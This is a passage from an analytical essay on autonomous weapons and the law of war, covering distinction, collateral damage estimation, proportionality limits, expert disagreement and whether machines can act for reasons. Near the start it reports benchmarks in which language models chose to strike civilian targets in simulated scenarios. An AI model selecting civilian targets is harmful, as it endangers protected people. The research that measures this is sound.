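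*Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) used KIIT-MiTA, a set of drone images with seven military classes, including "soldier", "tank" and "vehicle". These classes come closer to distinction, at least against an army in uniform. But the label "soldier" describes how someone looks from above, and a soldier who has just surrendered may look much the same. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) also used these images in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, and caution that the dataset doesn't cover the variety of real-world scenarios.

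Tests of language models measure whether a model can apply the rules to a written description of a situation, so the model doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models on their compliance with the law of war in 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 92%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model suited to portable devices, scored 31%. Across all models, 19% of the violations involved targeting civilians indiscriminately and 27% involved targeting protected sites.

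*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counted how often models chose to strike purely civilian targets in 14-turn simulations. The average was 3.47 strikes per simulation for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The margins of error are wide, though the difference between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 is statistically significant.

Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are a poor guide to current error rates. But they do show that a model can choose a civilian target even when a written description gives it the facts, which is a different kind of mistake from a camera misidentifying a book as a gun.

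### Wood's reply: attackers must distinguish, weapons need not

Wood thinks critics misunderstand the principle of distinction. Like Roorda, he holds that it binds attackers and not their weapons, since nobody considers rifles unlawful for being unable to tell a soldier from a civilian. But Wood applies the point to weapons known to misidentify people.

In Wood's main example, an enemy command centre stands next to an office building in a city. Five to ten civilians, including cleaners and secretaries, usually work in the command centre. The target is so important that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside and may harm people next door, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons moderately well. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a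 pistol. Wood expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians.

Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that attackers would even be obliged to use the drone because they have to minimise civilian harm. One might object that the bomb kills the cleaner by accident, whereas the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots. Wood replies that the drone isn't an agent and so can't attack anyone in the legal sense. It "executes processes" for the person who sent it, and that person is attacking the command centre in either case. Wood's view is very close to Leveringhaus's.

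The example is persuasive, but it depends on the building being a military objective. Suppose the attacker sends the same drone into the district of 10,000 people with orders to kill the fighters. There is no command centre, and the district as a whole isn't a military objective. The only lawful targets are the fighters, and only the drone's classifier directs the attack at them. If most of the people it flags are civilians, the commander can't reply that they were inside a target. Wood could accept this, since he holds that some uses of autonomous weapons are indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

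Wood also believes that critics demand too much certainty. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry clearing a trench may hear an enemy screaming in pain and have to hold fire, while the crew of a fast aircraft above can't know this and doesn't break the law by firing. Wood thinks the law's requirements for an autonomous weapon likewise depend on its sensors and its distance from the target.

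That is fair up to a point, but a commander chooses which weapon to send. If the commander could feasibly send soldiers to look, or a drone with a better camera, they would also have to justify choosing a weapon that detects less, because otherwise an army could reduce its obligations by buying worse sensors.

Wood is most cautious about wars in which fighters don't wear uniforms. In these wars, attackers often can't fire on someone until that person takes a direct part in the fighting. Wood thinks software can often recognise this by checking whether the person is armed and where the weapon is pointing. He concedes that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by telephone and people who carry supplies to combat units are hard to detect. A conservative program would treat all of them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence otherwise. It would probably have spared the girl, leaving her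 free to report the team's position, as she was in 2004.

### Verifying a particular person

According to Wood, commanders exercise distinction when they choose to use a weapon. Sari's argument about verification makes this harder to accept, because a commander who has chosen carefully still hasn't checked the person the weapon will strike. Sari develops the point in his Lieber Institute post. Norway's military manual requires attackers to locate "the right person" in a planned attack, and the American manual requires them to confirm that the object of attack is the intended target. In the *Karadžić* case, the appeals judges considered what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object under attack.

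In the command-centre example, the commander has verified the building but not the person holding the mop. That may be enough if the target is the building, as Wood maintains, but not if each person the drone selects is a separate target. The second reading seems to fit better, because the drone is designed to shoot people one at a time and leave the building standing.

Sari doesn't conclude that weapons that select their own targets are unlawful. Designers can make them meet the duty after launch, but each way of doing so is harder when the targets are people than when they are radars.

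The weapon could hand control back to an operator, along with its sensor data. The operator would then have to make much the same judgement about the girl as Scharre's team did, perhaps with poorer information. Sari also considers such a handover militarily self-defeating because it slows the attack.

The weapon could itself verify that a target is lawful. People can settle before launch that a Harpy may attack enemy radars, but whether a girl with goats is a lawful target depends on what she is doing and what her report is for, so nobody can settle it in advance. A machine that worked this out would be generating a targeting decision. Sari would assign a verification task to a machine only where the operator can anticipate how it will perform and account for its performance afterwards. If the machine classifies people, the operator would need to know its error rates and the likely proportion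 of fighters in the area.

Or the weapon could break off an attack whenever it cannot verify that the target may be attacked. Wood's conservative program is a version of this. This option would be the safest for civilians, but in a war against fighters without uniforms the weapon might hardly ever fire.

### What better technology would change

The sensor argument is the most likely to weaken. Scharre thinks machines could someday tell a rifle from a rake more reliably than people do, and Walsh can imagine computers making fewer such mistakes than humans. Better recognition would also reduce the false alarms in the base-rate example, though it would not change how many fighters live in the district. Fighters will also adapt, for example by hiding their rifles if a weapon attacks only people with visible ones.

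Technology could overcome part of the argument from context. A system that intercepted the girl's radio, translated what she said and connected it with fighters moving in the next valley would have more information than Scharre's team did. It could also follow an ammunition truck from the depot to find out where it was going. But a machine that drew the legal conclusion from this information and then fired would no longer fit Leveringhaus's description. As machines get better at handling context, it becomes harder to claim that they can't generate targeting decisions and less safe to assume that they only execute them.

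More data won't settle the cases in which the rules leave room for judgement. Engineers could train one machine on the view that people who build improvised bombs remain protected and another on the view that they sometimes don't. Even if both applied their training without error, one might attack a bomb-maker whom the other would not. Someone has to choose between the two views, and if nobody does so openly, the people who label the training examples will have made the choice.

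## A tank beside a school: weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

An enemy tank is parked against the wall of a school. Its status as a military target is clear, unlike that of bomb-makers, which the ICRC's experts argued about. The children inside the school are plainly civilians. A machine could classify both correctly, but it may attack only if the expected harm to the children is not excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying the tank.

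Better sensors would help much less with proportionality than with distinction. In easy cases, applying distinction means sorting objects into military and civilian, and someone can check the result afterwards by looking inside the lorry. Proportionality compares two very different forecasts, one of what an explosion will do to the people nearby and one of what losing the tank will do to the enemy's war effort. Even a commander who knew both for certain would still have to decide how many deaths are too many, and inspecting the site afterwards would not show whether that decision was right.

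### Estimating the harm

Software already helps with the first forecast. The American armed forces call the procedure collateral damage estimation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set out the policy for it, along with the rules for places that troops should normally leave alone. In outline, an analyst works through these steps:

1. Confirm the target and mark the schools, homes, hospitals and other protected places around it.
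2. Compare their distance from the target with the distance at which a weapon's blast and fragments are dangerous.
3. If a protected place is too close, look for a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another direction of attack.
4. If the danger remains, estimate the casualties from the number of people who are usually in the buildings at that time of day.

People can learn this technical skill fairly quickly. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) describes a five-day course that qualifies analysts, with 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises.

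Suppose 60 people are in the wing of the school nearest the tank during lessons, and a certain bomb has a 5% chance of killing each of them. The expected number of deaths is 60 × 0.05 = 3. With a small missile that has a 1% chance of killing each person, it is 0.6. At night, when the wing is empty, it is zero for both weapons.

The estimate can be wrong if its inputs are inaccurate or incomplete. Tables of how many people usually occupy a building don't include passers-by, and a school in wartime may be closed or full of families who have fled their homes. Defense Daily, a trade publication, quotes a suggestion that the United States should check its estimates against real results and recalibrate them, since they may be too high in some situations and too low in others.

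An average also doesn't show how likely each possible death toll is. The bomb in the example will probably kill a few people. Another bomb might have a 97% chance of harming nobody and a 3% chance of veering into a full assembly hall and killing 100. Its expected toll is also three, but a commander could reasonably regard it as a different risk.

Above all, the procedure doesn't determine whether three deaths would be excessive, because the calculation leaves out the tank's importance. An analyst could estimate the deaths perfectly without knowing why anyone wants to destroy the tank.

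Armies have sometimes tried to bridge this gap with a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the expected civilian deaths from a strike fall below it, a commander may be able to approve the strike without asking a superior. The limit mainly determines who decides, so a strike expected to kill four civilians may fall below a limit of five and still be unlawful if the target is a single lorry of little importance. But Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that the limit gradually replaces the judgement, so that commanders "rubber-stamp" whatever falls below it. Dorsey thinks decision-support systems make this worse because they produce estimates quickly and in large numbers, and present them as if they justified the attack. Journalists have reported similar numerical limits in Israel's campaign in Gaza.

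The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, regretted the change. She told Defense Daily that such a value forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable before they enter a theatre of war. Her concern seems reasonable, but so does the concern that commanders will stop discussing acceptable harm too early once they have a number.

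### 1.5 units for a life, 2 for a tank

To judge proportionality by itself, a machine would need a way to turn the estimate into a verdict. Leveringhaus and Giacca ask, sceptically, whether a civilian life should count as 1.5 units and the destruction of an enemy tank as 2, so that a machine can balance one against the other.

If harm simply may not exceed advantage, these values permit one civilian death per tank (1.5 is less than 2) and forbid two (3 is more than 2). But the law forbids *excessive* harm, which isn't the same as harm that is greater than the advantage. The machine therefore needs another number, the *p* in Kwik and colleagues' design, for how far harm may outweigh advantage. The most deaths it may accept per tank is then

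*p* × 2 / 1.5.

The limit is one civilian death if *p* is 1, six if *p* is 5, and thirteen if *p* is 10. Only this final rate of exchange affects what the machine does, although the units look like measurements of what a life and a tank are worth. Writing "six civilians per tank" directly would have made it more obvious that a person had to choose the number.

Leveringhaus and Giacca doubt that anyone could design such a scheme. Part of the difficulty is that lives and military advantage have no common scale, but a commander can set a limit without one. A commander who would accept one death to destroy the tank, but not fifty, has placed the limit somewhere between the two. A machine could do the same with a table, as the ethical governor does with its priorities from 1 to 5.

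The Israeli legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer proposes measuring military advantage, wherever possible, in lives saved on both sides. If the tank is shelling a town and will probably kill a dozen people by evening, the lives saved by destroying it can be compared with the lives lost in the strike. This is less helpful for a tank in reserve, where the number of lives saved would be close to a guess, and it leaves open whether a soldier's life should count for as much as a child's. Kremnitzer also suggests that commanders ask how many of their own civilians' deaths they would consider acceptable if the enemy made a similar attack for a similar advantage. Someone would have to answer that question before software could store the answer.

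A more serious problem is that the values depend on context. A tank aiming at a column of refugees matters more than one waiting for a new engine, and the tenth tank destroyed in a day may matter less than the first. The value therefore can't be fixed at 2, though a formula could take account of what the tank is doing, or a model could learn from examples people have scored. Such a system might do tolerably well on cases like its examples, but Leveringhaus and Giacca argue that the number of possible situations is indefinite, and that officers use experience to deal with the ones nobody listed.

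Their last example is the hardest for a weapon to deal with, because the value of destroying the tank may fall with gains on another front while the tank itself stays the same. A camera pointed at the tank will not record the difference. The rule requires weighing the harm expected from a specific attack, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains, but the advantage of that attack can depend on events and plans far away. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the advantage means that of the whole attack, and not only of isolated parts of it. A single strike may have little value except as part of a planned assault.

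Headquarters could send the weapon this information, perhaps as a new value for the tank. But then people would be judging the military advantage, and the weapon would only be estimating harm and comparing numbers. A machine could judge both only if it knew the commander's plans and understood how this tank mattered to them. Software at headquarters might manage this sooner than software on a small drone, because the plans are at headquarters.

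### Commanders trade lives for tanks too

One reply to all these objections is that human commanders also lack a common scale and have poor information about other fronts, yet whenever they approve a strike that may kill civilians, they treat some number of deaths as acceptable. If a commander's rough answer is legally good enough, perhaps a machine's should be too.

Leveringhaus and Giacca accept part of this. They note that officers sometimes get such decisions badly wrong despite extensive training, so the fair comparison is between machines and imperfect people. But they put the burden of proof on those who think machines could do better.

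The legal benchmark for this weighing is human judgement. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for an international prosecutor thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to agree on the relative weight of military advantage and civilian injury. It suggested using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". Dorsey describes this as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, using subjective reasoning, legal interpretation and a sense of the context. Dorsey adds that the judgement is meant to be difficult because so much is at stake.

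For the benchmark to be of much use in testing a machine, reasonable commanders would have to give roughly similar answers.

### How far experts disagree

An experiment with 1,483 people suggests that they don't. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes the experiment in detail in Hebrew, and *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) is the journal version.

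All participants read about two possible attacks in the same imaginary war. Country B has invaded country A without justification, and after two weeks of heavy losses A gets a chance to bomb B's main military headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value. The other target is a fairly small air base, one of B's three, and its loss would only weaken B's air attacks in the area. Both targets are next to densely populated districts. Participants were told to assume that A had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that they would judge only proportionality.

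They first had to say whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. Then they chose whether to allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians would die, or up to a number of civilian deaths they had to name. They could also reply that they had no reasoned answer.

The experts largely agreed on the first question. About 90% of the academics and more than 94% of the officers considered each target legitimate. Both groups tended to avoid the two extreme answers, which suggests they understood the principle. The public's answers split fairly evenly among the three options.

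The table shows the median limit on civilian deaths among those who named one, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Group | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of these academics would have accepted at most 50 civilian deaths in an attack on the headquarters, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. A few very large answers raised the officers' average to 11,448.

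Statman and colleagues looked for groups of experts who agreed more closely. They divided the range of the middle half of each group's answers by the group's median and counted a result of 1 or less as reasonable agreement. When they split the experts by nationality, no group met this standard for either target. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with 1.15 for the headquarters, while American officers had 5.43 for the same target. The Americans also gave higher numbers. Neither an academic's field nor an officer's combat experience made a real difference.

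The experts did better in other ways. On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle requires, whereas the public showed no significant difference. The experiment also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two targets and whether the text mentioned a toll of 30 deaths. At least one of these affected the academics and the public, but none had a detectable effect on the officers. Dorsey fears that a commander who sees the software's first casualty estimate will stay close to it even when new information suggests a different number. The officers' results are mildly reassuring on this point, but their sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect, and reading the number 30 in a questionnaire is not much like relying on an official estimate.

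Some of the disagreement may be less worrying than it looks. The descriptions of the military advantage were vague, so two officers might have agreed on the principle but imagined headquarters of very different importance. Kremnitzer, in a reply printed with the report, gives this as one cause, along with the vagueness of the rule and people's conflicting moral intuitions about killing bystanders. Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for the headquarters. Commanders also normally accept or reject a particular plan, which may be easier than stating a maximum.

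But more detail wouldn't establish how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that nobody can say what number to multiply military value by to get the permitted number of deaths. The researchers had hoped experts would help them find that number. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), concludes that such wide disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance in real cases.

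### What the disagreement means for machines

The officers' disagreement weakens the argument that proportionality judgements should be left to people because people make them well. It also makes it very hard to show that a machine makes them well. Engineers can test a tank detector against photographs of tanks, but they have no agreed answer to test against for a strike expected to kill 80 people at the headquarters. To train a system on the officers' judgements, they would first have to choose which officers it should follow.

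Every copy of a machine would apply the same limit, so a village's fate would no longer depend on which officer is on duty. But one person's choice would then govern every strike. If an army set the limit for such headquarters at 200, no individual commander's reluctance would make any difference. Three quarters of the officers who named a number would have drawn the line at or below 200.

Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan want to keep the principle. They point out that experts recognise clearly excessive harm, and think the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind when they wrote "excessive". This suggests a modest role for software, which could block attacks that almost everyone would consider excessive and leave the many less clear cases to people. It would still need a numerical threshold, but an army could set it where disagreement is rare.

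In another reply, the law professor Amichai Cohen draws a different conclusion. He thinks "excessive" is deliberately vague and that the real protection for civilians comes from the duty to take precautions before an attack and the duty to investigate afterwards if civilians have died. According to Cohen, the few international convictions concerning proportionality all involved a failure to take precautions.

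Most of these duties fall before or after the strike, which supports the idea that people can do the weighing in advance. But Cohen also holds that the decision should lie with whoever in the force knows most about the likely effect on civilians, subject to how urgent the attack is. If a weapon searches for hours, the person who made the decision at launch may no longer be the one who knows most when it fires.

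### A limit set at 09:00

To get around the problem, Leveringhaus and Giacca suggested, as described earlier, that an operator make the value judgements and then program the robot with what it needs. Suppose an operator does this. An enemy tank somewhere in a town covers a bridge that friendly troops have to cross at noon. At 09:00 the operator launches a drone to find and destroy the tank, and sets a limit of three expected civilian deaths. Assume that the operator has thought hard about this number and that it is defensible.

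At 11:00 the troops capture another bridge upstream. They no longer need the first one, and the tank now guards a road that nobody intends to use. If asked now, the operator would say the tank isn't worth the death of a single child. At 11:20 the drone finds the tank beside the school, estimates 2.5 expected deaths, and fires because 2.5 is less than 3.

An engineer could find no mistake in what the drone did. It attacked the right tank, its estimate was sound and it stayed within the limit. Leveringhaus's description fits this drone very well, yet nobody would have approved the attack at 11:20. The operator's reasoning for the limit depended on the bridge, but the program contains only the limit.

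If the pupils came out to play at 10:30, a drone with a good camera might count them and raise its estimate of civilian harm. The camera would not show whether destroying the tank still offered the same military advantage. The drone may therefore keep updating its estimate of harm for hours while its estimate of advantage goes out of date, which could make the whole assessment look more current than it is.

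An old limit can allow too many civilian deaths, but it can also be too strict. If the upstream attack had failed and the first bridge had become the only way out for a trapped battalion, the operator might have accepted more than three deaths. The drone, still applying the old limit, would have held fire, and soldiers might have died.

### Shorter missions, recall and renewal

The simplest remedy is a time limit. Suppose the tank has a 10% chance of losing its importance each hour. The chance that this has happened is 10% after one hour, 19% after two and 47% after six (1 − 0.9⁶). Limiting the drone to one hour instead of six therefore makes a pointless attack near the end of the mission much less likely. The operator can then reassess the situation and decide whether to launch another drone.

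A time limit restores regular human judgement, but only between missions. Within the hour, the drone still applies the old number, even if the other bridge falls after ten minutes. Short missions are also less effective militarily, because the drone may have to turn back just before the tank appears.

**Recall** goes further, since it lets a person apply the principle to the new facts. Without something like it, the duty to cancel an attack that has become disproportionate has no effect after launch. But in the twenty minutes between the capture of the bridge and the strike, news of the capture must reach someone who remembers that the bridge was the reason for the limit, that person must realise which drone is affected, and the radio link must work. This is plausible with one drone. An operator with forty in the air, each launched for a different reason, could easily miss the connection.

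An army can reduce this danger by making the drone break off its attack unless an operator reconfirms it every fifteen minutes. If jamming or distraction prevented the operator from doing so, the tank would escape, but the drone would not kill the children. The drone would still estimate the harm and choose when to strike within each fifteen-minute period. Reconfirming could become a formality if the operator only pressed a button, so it would help to display the original reason for the attack each time ("covers the bridge needed at noon") and ask whether it is still true. This safeguard would not work for weapons that have to operate out of contact, an ability that is a large part of autonomous weapons' appeal to armed forces.

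### Advance control directives

People would have to write the conditions beforehand for weapons that are out of contact. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes doing this formally through an **advance control directive**, which would state what an autonomous system may and may not do while humans can't intervene. The proposal is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

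Most of the work takes place before anyone writes the directive. The commander goes through possible scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. They slow down events too fast for a human to follow, such as a cyber defence, and speed up tedious ones, such as a long undersea patrol. The resulting directive describes the system and the conditions it can operate in, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It also requires the system to keep records for a later review. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, it should have a directive that sets out the justification, but doesn't recommend any particular weapon.

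For the tank, the directive could include the missing premise, for example by allowing up to three expected civilian deaths while friendly troops need the bridge and none otherwise. This is clearly better than an unconditional limit of three, and the commander would have had time to think about it.

But the drone can't detect whether troops *need* a bridge. The author of the directive would have to replace the need with something measurable, such as "until 10:30" or "unless friendly radio beacons appear north of the river". These are signatures for military advantage, and they can fail in the same way as signatures for targets. If the troops who crossed upstream had lost their beacons, the drone would still attack. If the condition were instead "while the tank is still important enough", the drone would have to judge the tank's importance itself, and would then be generating part of the targeting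 decision.

A directive therefore restores human judgement for situations that people foresaw and could describe in terms the weapon can measure. The weapon must still determine which of those situations it is in, and do something when none of them fits. A careful directive would tell it to hold fire when none fits, but the weapon would have to detect that first.

Devitt acknowledges that this is hard. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to achieve what matters, because conditions change quickly near the end of life and few people can discuss every possibility in enough depth. Devitt advises anyone who wants to deploy autonomous systems in confusing conflicts to take this evidence seriously. Devitt also cites a warning from war, the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British. On the other hand,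 machines can be restricted to a few functions and won't depart from what the commander authorised.

In a hospital, a relative or doctor reads the patient's directive at the bedside and may see that the patient never imagined this situation. No one reads the commander's directive this way when the drone is over the school. A patient's directive also puts only the patient's life at risk, whereas a commander's risks the lives of people who have agreed to nothing. Devitt notes that commanders risk blame and moral injury, but these aren't comparable to the children's risk of being killed.

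Allowing the drone to fire only when its estimate of civilian harm is zero avoids most of these difficulties. The drone then doesn't need a value for the tank's importance, which could go out of date, and nobody has to decide how much civilian harm that importance would justify. The drone still has to estimate the harm correctly, and the tank still has to be a lawful target. But the tank is safe from this weapon for as long as it stays beside the school, and an enemy who learns of the rule will have a reason to park there.

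## Judgement without rules: the sociopathic soldier and tests of language models

A commander who writes instructions for a drone will always leave some cases out. Longer directives and better sensors can reduce the number of these cases, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think part of the problem would remain with any technology. They offer two objections to autonomous weapons that are meant to hold despite any technical progress, and not to apply equally to machines such as driverless cars. The first is that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, so no program can exercise it. The second is that killing in war should be done for the right reasons, and a machine can't act for reasons at all.

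They have in mind weapons more advanced than those in use today, and exclude even Phalanx in automatic mode. They imagine a machine whose decisions, within a narrow field, its builders might not understand. Their arguments are therefore mainly about weapons that would generate targeting decisions.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The legal scholar John Danaher, in a blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), sets out the argument about rules in two premises:

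1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, which means writing it out as a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.

If both are true, no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues spend most of their effort on the second premise. They rely on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that even the best generalisations about how to behave "hold only for the most part". However carefully someone drafts a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles are part of moral judgement at all. In his view, a fact that counts for an act in one situation can count against it in another. If a man is running towards a checkpoint, that is usually a reason for the guards to raise their weapons, but it is a reason to let him through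 if shells are landing behind him.

The premise doesn't depend on one school of ethics. Purves and colleagues cite utilitarians and Kantians who also think that applying a principle takes judgement. John Stuart Mill, for example, wrote that any rule of conduct will sometimes need an exception. Proportionality requires such judgement, since an officer can know the rule by heart and still not know whether three deaths are excessive.

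People might differ from computers in having consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. Purves and colleagues don't choose between these, because they believe computers can't have any of them. They draw on Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

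The first premise is weaker than it looks because, although every program consists of instructions, they don't have to state the principles the program applies. Nobody has written down a complete set of rules for telling a tank from a lorry in a photograph, yet software can learn to do it from labelled examples. Danaher suggests that machines could learn moral principles from sample cases in the same way, or that engineers might one day emulate a human brain. He also warns against claims about what artificial intelligence can't do even in principle, because they tend to be disproved. So the argument may show only that nobody can build a machine with moral judgement by drafting a rulebook.

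People also acquire judgement partly through examples and correction. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so it would be useful for them to interpret and respond to human blame. But learning from examples requires agreed answers, and there are none about targeting bomb-makers or about proportionality.

Others reply that the machine may not need moral judgement. The philosopher Susanne Burri, quoted in Arandjelović's *A case for "killer robots"* (2023), thinks it is enough if a conscientious commander uses the weapon only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. Coffin, a US Navy lawyer, takes a similar view in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019). He would limit weapons to decisions with no ethical component, and thinks they could then comply with the law in some situations, particularly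 at sea against an enemy of similar strength. Both replies work for the tank-hunting drone, whose commander has already exercised the judgement, but not for a weapon told to attack "any military objective".

### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

Purves and colleagues would object to a machine even if it always reached the right verdict, and they use two imaginary soldiers to explain why.

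The racist soldier fights on the just side of a war, for instance defending a country under attack. He obeys the rules on how to fight and kills only people he may lawfully kill, but he enlisted because he hates the enemy as a race. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes him killing scores of enemy soldiers out of this hatred, with no sense of duty and no regret that the killing is necessary. Purves and colleagues expect readers to feel that deploying him would be wrong. Since he breaks no rule, they think the likely explanation is that he acts for the wrong reasons.

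A machine doesn't hate anyone, so they add a second case, the sociopathic soldier, who feels no hatred and is unmoved by other people's deaths. He can't appreciate that he needs a moral reason to kill a person. Madock describes him as killing "indiscriminately", but this would spoil the example, because indiscriminate killing is wrong whatever the killer's state of mind. The case is a useful test only if he kills the same people a conscientious soldier would, but doesn't care about their deaths.

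Whether the argument about this soldier also applies to the machine depends on what it takes to act for a reason. Some philosophers think it takes something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of an act. Others think the consideration has to strike the agent as important. Purves and colleagues hold that software is capable of neither. A drone may hold fire because a clinic is marked on its map, but the patients' lives are not its reason for doing so. They conclude that if it is wrong to send the sociopathic soldier to war, it is also wrong to send the drone.

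Armies already contain some sociopaths, because they are hard to screen out. Purves and colleagues regard this as regrettable, but think that expecting a few to get in is importantly different from deploying large numbers of them as a national policy. Buying thousands of autonomous weapons would be more like deploying sociopaths as a policy.

### Does the intuition carry over to machines?

These soldiers probably make people uneasy partly because of what they might do next. A man who hates the enemy may well mistreat prisoners when no officer is watching, and only discipline restrains a man who is indifferent to deaths. The thought experiments stipulate that both follow the rules, but people's reactions may still reflect what they know about real racists and sociopaths. A drone might also behave badly in a situation nobody tested, but not out of a desire it had been holding back.

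The soldiers also fall short of a standard that applies to people, who ought to care about killing someone. Indifference is therefore a defect in a soldier but not in an artillery shell. Someone who objects to the sociopath because of his character has no obvious reason to object to a machine, which has no character.

Purves and colleagues also imagine a state that adopts a policy of deploying racists, and so endorses their motives. This makes the case worse, but it doesn't apply to a state that buys drones, because drones have no hatred for the state to endorse. The cases are still similar in that nobody who regards the victim's death as a serious matter makes the decision to kill. That is a real loss if the machine generates the decision. But the commander who gives the order to attack enemy tanks until 18:00 may have thought about the crews' deaths and had good reasons for accepting them.

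An ordinary landmine has no reasons for killing anyone either. Purves and colleagues accept that their argument raises an objection to an "autonomous" landmine that doesn't apply to the ordinary kind, because only the autonomous mine would choose whom to kill. They also grant that the autonomous mine could be better because it would spare civilians. Suppose it only checks whether the person approaching matches a description of enemy soldiers that its users have approved. It then chooses in much the same sense as the tank-hunting drone does. It is hard to see why adding this check should create a new moral objection to killing the same soldier.

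The unease is widespread. Coffin cites an Ipsos survey, published in January 2019, in which 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Of those opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Ipsos didn't ask them what makes it a moral line. In a later article, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether the killer is a machine or a person.

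### Bad motives, and no motives

Many philosophers separate whether an act is permissible from whether the agent deserves credit for it. A surgeon who operates only for the money may still do exactly what the patient needs. Likewise, if an enemy tank is about to fire on a village, the racist soldier is surely permitted to destroy it, and it would be strange to order him to wait because he would enjoy firing. His hatred is a reason to think badly of him and perhaps to keep him out of the army, but it doesn't obviously make the shot wrong.

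Purves and colleagues disagree, arguing that acting rightly requires the right intention. Just war theory has traditionally required a right intention of those who decide to go to war, and they extend this requirement to those who fight it. But they don't think this rules out autonomous weapons in every case. They consider their objection one strong reason among others, which could be outweighed if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

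Danaher distinguishes three kinds of mistake:

- An empirical mistake is getting the facts wrong, such as taking a farmer for a fighter.
- A practical mistake is carrying out a sound decision badly, for instance by firing too late.
- A moral mistake is failing to use the right moral judgement as a guide.

A machine might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than a soldier but, on Purves and colleagues' view, still make moral ones. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound judgement who picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the battlefield, and a machine without moral reasons that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 inappropriate targets and the machine 50. It would be very hard to justify the extra 150 by saying that the soldier meant well. These figures are invented, and no one has shown such an advantage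 for a real weapon.

Real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argues that a weapon that can't act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, soldiers' motives would be a reason to send people only if the soldiers were ideal. But if good reasons have positive value, an army in which nine out of ten soldiers act for them might be better in that respect than one in which nobody does. Young's conclusion follows only if avoiding bad reasons matters more than having good ones.

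A more direct reply is that the weapon has no motives. A post on the Blog of the APA argues that autonomous weapons inherit their goals from people and can malfunction but can't commit war crimes. If Robillard is right that the weapon is more like an institution than an agent, the reasons that matter belong to the people who built and launched it. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but concedes that the strongest form of his argument requires the robot itself to be doing the killing. If people are killing by means of the robot, the argument has to rest on social conventions about respect. Similarly, if the commander is the one who kills, the commander can meet the demand for right reasons.

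Madock attempts a quicker refutation. He imagines a war that both sides have agreed to fight only with robots, in an area without civilians. He argues that this war must be permissible because nobody dies, but that Purves and colleagues would have to condemn it because the robots still act for no reasons. He considers that absurd. But their objection is to machines that make life-and-death decisions, and a robot that destroys another robot isn't making one, so they could accept Madock's war and still object to a robot that kills people.

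### Language models and the laws of war

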